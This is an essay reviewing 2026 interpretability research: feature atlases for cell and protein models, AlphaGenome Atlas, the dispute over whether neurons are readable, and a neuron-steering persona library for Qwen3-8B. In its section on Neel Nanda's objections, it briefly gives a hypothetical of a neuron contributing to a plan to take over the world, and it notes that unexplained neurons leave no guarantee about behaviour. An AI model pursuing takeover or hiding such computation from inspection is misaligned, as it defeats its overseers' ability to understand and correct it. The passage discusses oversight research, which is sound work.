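Geneformer and scGPT are models of cells. Their input is a list of genes and how active each one is in a particular cell, with each gene treated as a token. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models and published the results as two web atlases. The atlases have pages for 82,525 features across Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 across scGPT's 12. Biologists can search them by gene or biological process.

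Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions. But this figure is the total number of features across 18 dictionaries, and he set the size of each to four times the number of dimensions. Larger dictionaries would probably have produced a larger figure. Nearly all the features tested also tend to be active together with some feature in another layer, so the total may count many concepts more than once.

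A program annotated each feature by taking the 20 genes on which the feature was most active and checking whether any gene groups from five databases were over-represented among them. For example, if 5 percent of all genes were involved in cell division, a random set of 20 would contain about one such gene, so a feature with eight would get the cell division annotation. This method gave at least one annotation to 52 percent of Geneformer's features and 31 percent of scGPT's.

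Genes can be active in the same cells for different reasons. Gene A may switch on gene B, or a third gene may control both. Information about which genes are active together helps a model fill in a missing value, but predicting the effect of a drug that blocks gene A requires knowing which gene controls which.

Kendiukhov tested for this second kind of knowledge using existing data from experiments on a line of leukaemia cells. Each experiment used CRISPR interference to turn down one gene without cutting it. Kendiukhov ran cells from 100 of these experiments through Geneformer and compared their feature activations with those of untreated cells. In 48 of the experiments, the targeted gene codes for a transcription factor, a protein that controls other genes, and the TRRUST database lists some of the genes it controls. If Geneformer's features reflect regulation, turning down a transcription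 factor should affect features associated with those genes.

At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 experiments, so the features do respond to changes in the cell. But the changed features matched the listed genes for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. Kendiukhov then trained another autoencoder on a wider variety of cells, in case the first had been trained on too few kinds. Five transcription factors matched this time, but none of the original three was among them, as one would expect if most of the matches were luck.

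Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that Geneformer lacks regulatory knowledge, and an earlier study of its attention weights reached a similar conclusion. But the test is hard to pass because only about 2.5 features changed per experiment on average, TRRUST lists only a fraction of the real relationships, and Kendiukhov tried only one dictionary size. The result is a strong reason not to read these feature pages as a map of which genes control which, but it is weaker evidence that Geneformer lacks this information.

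Another test in the same paper gave a more favourable result. Kendiukhov set each of 50 well-annotated Geneformer features to zero and measured how much the output changed. The median change was 2.36 times as large for genes that fitted the feature's annotation as for other genes. The method itself produces some of this difference, because a feature's annotation comes from the genes on which it is most active, and removing the feature tends to affect those genes most. For scGPT the ratio was 0.98, almost no difference, but that test replaced the real activity of every gene with the same number, so the result may reveal little about the model.

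### Discoveries, errors and the reference list

Scoring features against annotations is circular for anyone hoping to learn new biology, because the highest-scoring features are those that best match what biologists have already recorded.

A real discovery can lower a feature's score. If a feature is active at 100 sites and 60 of them are in the reference list, its precision is 0.6, whether the other 40 are mistakes or real sites that nobody has recorded. In both cases, a browser that sorts by F1 will rank the feature below one that merely reproduces the list.

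Such gaps are common. Swiss-Prot concepts match fewer than 20 percent of the features in InterPLM. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading database of short functional patterns in proteins had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding these patterns by experiment is slow. At least some of the unmatched features are therefore probably not noise.

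Kendiukhov looked for signs of meaning in Geneformer's unannotated features. Between 95 and 98.5 percent of them tend to be active together with annotated features, in groups that correspond to processes such as metabolism or cell division. But each layer has only 6 to 12 groups, which include almost every feature, so almost any unannotated feature would share a group with annotated ones. Kendiukhov acknowledges this and concludes only that most of the unannotated features are probably not random noise.

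Automatic labels don't remove the circularity either. Simon and Zou had Claude describe features from example proteins, but they also gave it Swiss-Prot's information about those proteins. In May 2026, Biohub, a research organisation in California, released ESM Atlas, a much larger protein resource based on 16,384 features of a model named ESMC. Biohub says AI agents wrote the feature descriptions by mapping the features onto known biology from protein databases. A feature for something new may therefore get the name of the most similar known thing, as when Network Dissection labelled a neuron for horizontal lines "crosswalk".

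ESM Atlas can still help people find something new, because its features can suggest what an unknown protein does. According to Biohub's *ESM Atlas*, it provides feature activations for about 6.8 billion proteins, including many unannotated ones from environmental samples. If an unknown protein from soil has the same active features as a family of enzymes that digest plastic, a biologist has a reason to make the protein and test it on plastic. This inference depends more on which proteins activate the features than on how the features are labeled.

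In all this work, researchers need to test both whether the model uses a feature and whether that feature corresponds to something in living things. They can test the first by changing activations, but no experiment on the model can show the second. For example, a protein model may rely on a pattern that exists only because biologists have sequenced some groups of organisms far more than others.

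The laboratory experiment depends on what the feature suggests. Some possibilities are:

| Suggestion from a feature | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Two positions are essential to an enzyme | Change each amino acid and measure the enzyme's activity | Activity falls more than after changes at similar positions where the feature is inactive |
| An amino acid makes a protein more stable | Replace it and measure the temperature at which the protein unfolds | The protein unfolds at a lower temperature |
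| One gene controls a group of others | Turn the gene down and measure the others soon afterwards | The predicted genes change before others do |

The comparison positions in the first row matter because many changes to an enzyme damage it. Without them, almost any feature that is active on important-looking parts of proteins would seem to pass.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* offers candidates for the second experiment. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments. Features associated with heat-resistant nanobodies were active on parts already known to stabilise them, and also on amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. The activity on known parts makes these amino acids more credible candidates but doesn't confirm that they affect stability. Experts still had to analyse the features manually to work out what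 each one meant.

### An atlas of predictions

AlphaGenome Atlas, released by Google DeepMind on 8 September 2026, stores a model's predictions rather than its features, though it looks similar to a feature atlas. The model, AlphaGenome, predicts how DNA changes affect processes such as gene activity in different tissues. Each of the human genome's three billion letters could change into any of three others, which makes about nine billion possible single-letter variants. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes a database of predictions for all of them, with a single score that ranks variants by their likely impact.

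Much of the benefit comes from doing the computing in advance, as with OpenAI Microscope. In Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*, the geneticist Jonathan Sebat says that his laboratory can now look up what it used to compute. But the atlas contains only the model's outputs, not information about which internal components produced them. The features in the site's "feature attributions" are categories of evidence, such as RNA splicing, rather than directions in AlphaGenome's activations.

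Predictions about DNA are also easier to check than feature pages, because nobody has to interpret them first. Researchers at the Broad Institute and their colleagues used the scores to search for overlooked causes of rare diseases and found a variant affecting *DNM1*, a gene linked to a severe form of epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant would make cells splice the gene's RNA in the wrong place and produce a protein that was too long. Google DeepMind reports that experimental screens confirmed the prediction and found nearby variants with similar effects. DeepMind chose this one success itself, and Scientific American describes the atlas as far less accurate than the company's earlier database of protein structures. Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, calls the atlas's impact score a starting point for choosing which variants to study.

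The addresses in AlphaGenome Atlas will also remain valid if DeepMind trains a better model, because each one refers to a position in the human genome. DeepMind can replace every prediction and keep the same nine billion entries. A feature number such as 19746 is valid only for the autoencoder it came from.

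## The dispute over readable neurons, 2026

A neuron keeps its number for as long as its model exists, so neurons, if people could read them, would be more durable atlas entries than the features of any one autoencoder. The best-known evidence that people can't read them comes from one neuron in InceptionV1. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction to superposition, repeats the usual description that this neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

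On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a co-author of *Zoom In*, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he concludes that this neuron detects one thing, a V shape. He had seen its grid of pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. "Cats and cars" predicts none of this, so the V shape is the better hypothesis, though it still came from looking at examples. A stricter test would use drawings of plain Vs with no object and of car fronts with the V rounded off. Schubert and colleagues used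 drawn images to test high-low frequency detectors. If the neuron stayed active on the rounded cars, it would be responding to cars as well as to the shape.

Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before. When he is stuck on a neuron, he tries to describe it without listing nouns. This is useful advice for anyone who labels neurons, because a label that lists the objects in the pictures that activate a neuron most can be accurate and still miss what those objects have in common.

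Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition, a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layers. They thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Storage that nothing reads would be useless to the network, so the objection is serious for this circuit. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind, but one bad example doesn't show that superposition never occurs.

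Sparse autoencoders give some support to the older view. Liv Gorton trained them on InceptionV1's early layers for *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), and they split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Either account could explain the split. An autoencoder takes the whole layer as input, including other neurons that can distinguish a cat from a car, so it could learn separate features for the two even if one neuron detects only their common shape. Gorton also found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. These are harder to explain on Cammarata's account, because a neuron that generalises too far would not cause a separate detector to be spread across a combination of other neurons. Gorton's study did not cover the later layer that contains the cat-and-car neuron.

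### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one meaning and grows offshoots, which can grow their own. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone viewing the trained neuron's page would see two seemingly unrelated groups of examples, because the step that connects them is easy to overlook.

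Superposition also predicts neurons with several meanings, but under that hypothesis the meanings share a neuron because they rarely occur together, not because they are alike. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so a reader learns almost nothing from seeing two things share a neuron. Under recursive generalization, the grouping is a clue to how the network treats them.

The two accounts also differ on what a smaller network should look like. Under superposition, each neuron in a smaller network should have more unrelated meanings. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the small ones have coarser neurons instead. For example, a small network has one neuron for cars in general where a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. These versions include later improvements in network design, which he says made 99 to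 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He has put the retrained network online to browse.

He also retrained the original design and followed its least readable neurons as they developed. They added meanings close to the ones they already had, rather than arbitrary ones. This is better evidence than looking at a finished neuron, where a person can invent a chain after the fact. Training the same network from several seeds would be another useful check, because groupings based on similarity should tend to recur while arbitrary ones should change from run to run.

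Another language example shows how hard such a neuron can be to recognise. In a passage of the essay quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron that was active mostly on "pr", but also on strings of base64 and some Bengali. He expected an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words again. In base64, "pro" becomes "cHJv", so a reader who sees only the passages has little chance of spotting the connection. Comparing the neuron's activity on newly encoded words that begin with "pr" and others that begin with "pl" would test whether it really responds to "pr".

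### Ninety percent of poles

The essay's most quoted result comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

A pole is apparently one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. Neurons in recent language models have two ends because of how they compute their activation. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of its inputs, called the gate g and the up value u, and outputs

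a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The gate therefore decides whether the neuron is active, and the up value decides the sign:

| Gate g | Up value u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A neuron that is strongly positive on legal text and strongly negative on recipes could count as two clean poles in Cammarata's audit, but someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic. If each pole independently had a 90 percent chance of being clean, only 81 percent of neurons would have two clean poles.

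Hindustan Times also reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. The figure from his 2023 project with Bills and colleagues was 1.7 percent. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, that was 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, each with a label that explained more than half the variance in its activations (a correlation of about 0.7 or higher).

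| Model and year | What was counted | Standard | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All neurons | An automatic label predicts the activations well | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | about 90% |

GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools and a different standard. A neuron can have a single meaning that GPT-4 failed to describe in 2023, or one main meaning that predicts its activations poorly. Sampling error matters much less, since with 500 neurons it would typically shift the result by about two percentage points. thezvi makes the same objection to comparing 1.7 with 90 percent, though he considers the essay an important contribution.

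Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on the standard, including how far down the activation range to look. A neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. He says that including weak activations adds related meanings more often than it makes a neuron unintelligible. His tools also caused some false alarms. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often detects that the word "boat" comes next, which the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. He included a single score because early reviewers wanted a number, and he asks readers not to rely on it too heavily.

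### Neel Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

The objection is hard to answer with more examples of the same kind, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata proposes that when a neuron has two or three meanings, people should treat them as belonging together. Under that rule, very few neurons could fail to count as readable. Annotators had also seen patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in its neurons, so a high share of neurons with a recognisable theme is weak evidence by itself. For stronger evidence,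 the same judges would need to rate both neurons and random directions without knowing which were which.

Nanda also worries that people may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The same reasoning holds for any network, because a later neuron adds up contributions from many earlier ones and can respond to a combination that no single page describes.

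Cammarata replies that each explanation constrains the ones around it, as in a crossword, so the last gaps should become easier to fill. He also suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than pulling out one vague concept such as deception, which he expects to consist of many smaller parts. This is a good argument for continuing to fill in an atlas, but it doesn't give Nanda the guarantee he wants. If 2 to 4 percent of poles also remained unexplained in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model with 442,368 neurons, that would leave roughly 18,000 to 35,000 unexplained poles, and nobody could say in advance which ones were harmless.

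Neurons with exactly one meaning each would not end the debate about superposition either, because their outputs would still have to overlap in the residual stream. Every neuron in a language model adds its output to this stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

### What neurons predict and what they write

Other researchers had already found reasons to return to neurons. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Tracing through neurons also avoids the substitute model that attribution graphs depend on.

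The technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November with an atlas of neurons. The paper covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. It is not an independent check of the Qwen3-32B audit, because Cammarata is a co-author, or a repeat of it, because the model is different. The paper replaces "one meaning" with something easier to test.

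For each neuron, the team traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections into what they call modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with a far larger causal effect than the others. The paper includes random directions as a baseline, and the team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

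To test how much the weak activations matter, the team also switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. This partly justifies Cammarata's focus on strong activations. But average loss can rise only slightly even when one rarely used skill is seriously damaged, which is the kind of gap that worries Nanda.

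AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways. A second model used them to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95 percent of the time. EleutherAI had pointed out that random text makes this comparison easy. In a harder test, simulated activations replaced a neuron's strong ones inside the model and recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. A model also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This shows that a description captures what activates a neuron most strongly, though it may omit things that activate it less.

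In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron with activation a adds a × w, where w is a fixed list of weights, so only the size and sign of what it adds can change. They interpreted w with the Jacobian Lens and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

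One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It adds the token "John" when the model processes text about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer John. A visitor who saw only these two kinds of text would probably call the neuron polysemantic. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues' database doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only for negative activations, so it has one useful pole and adds a multiple of −w.

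The finding of about 1 percent therefore supports a narrower claim than the essay's, because it concerns what neurons write, and a neuron can write one thing in response to several kinds of input. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, as Huang and colleagues had found for GPT-2 XL. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could follow how the model recalls it, but would need to read many pages.

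### Asking a model who it is, 884,736 times

The *Neuron Persona Library* is an atlas of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, based entirely on their effects on the output. It records how the model answers "Who are you?" when pushed along each neuron's output direction, once upwards and once downwards. Normally the model answers that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 final replies, or 3.9 percent, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it replied "I am a smallpox virus" when pushed upwards along the output direction of neuron 271 in layer 7.

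Visitors can search these replies, sort them by weirdness, or look up a neuron by its layer and number. A map shows each layer as a square and each neuron as a dot, coloured by the category of its reply. Besides the personas, *Neuron Persona Library* lists 35,074 off-topic replies and 8,827 in which the model was still an assistant but notably strange.

To push neuron n, the program adds a multiple of the neuron's output weights w to the residual stream after the neuron's layer:

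new vector = old vector + c × w, with c = ± α × r / |w|.

Here r is the typical length of the residual-stream vector at that layer, and α sets the strength. Dividing by |w| gives every push the same relative size, α × r, regardless of how large the neuron's weights are. The program starts at α = 1.25 and, if the reply is incoherent, tries again at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5. This took 1,891,603 replies in all, an average of more than two per push.

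A strength of 1.25 means adding a vector 1.25 times as long as the one already there. If the two are at right angles, the result has a cosine similarity of only 0.62 to the original. The effect of such a large addition is weak evidence of what the neuron does at the strengths it reaches in ordinary text. A neuron that is never active would have no examples on a normal page, but it could still have a vivid persona here.

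Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies change when the program processes the prompts in different batches. Personas are more stable, and 536 of 580 clear ones reproduced when the makers reran them in three batch layouts. At the same failure rate, about 2,600 of the 34,220 personas would not reproduce, and less clear ones may do worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned the categories and persona names, and no human has checked them. The makers also warn that a neuron may act differently on another prompt.

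Even so, these pages show that adding a neuron's output direction can change the answer, which a list of passages about smallpox can't show. They show results for both signs, so a visitor can see whether the two poles have different effects. The library also includes neurons that no one would have tried steering with based on their top-activating examples.

A sensible next step for neuron 271 would be to check its examples to see whether it is active on text about viruses. A researcher could then set it to zero while the model answers questions about smallpox, and repeat the identity question with smaller pushes from the neuron's natural range. The library's description of its method also includes no control with random directions. If random pushes of the same length produced personas about 4 percent of the time, the smallpox virus persona might reflect how Qwen3-8B reacts to a large disturbance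 more than anything specific to neuron 271.
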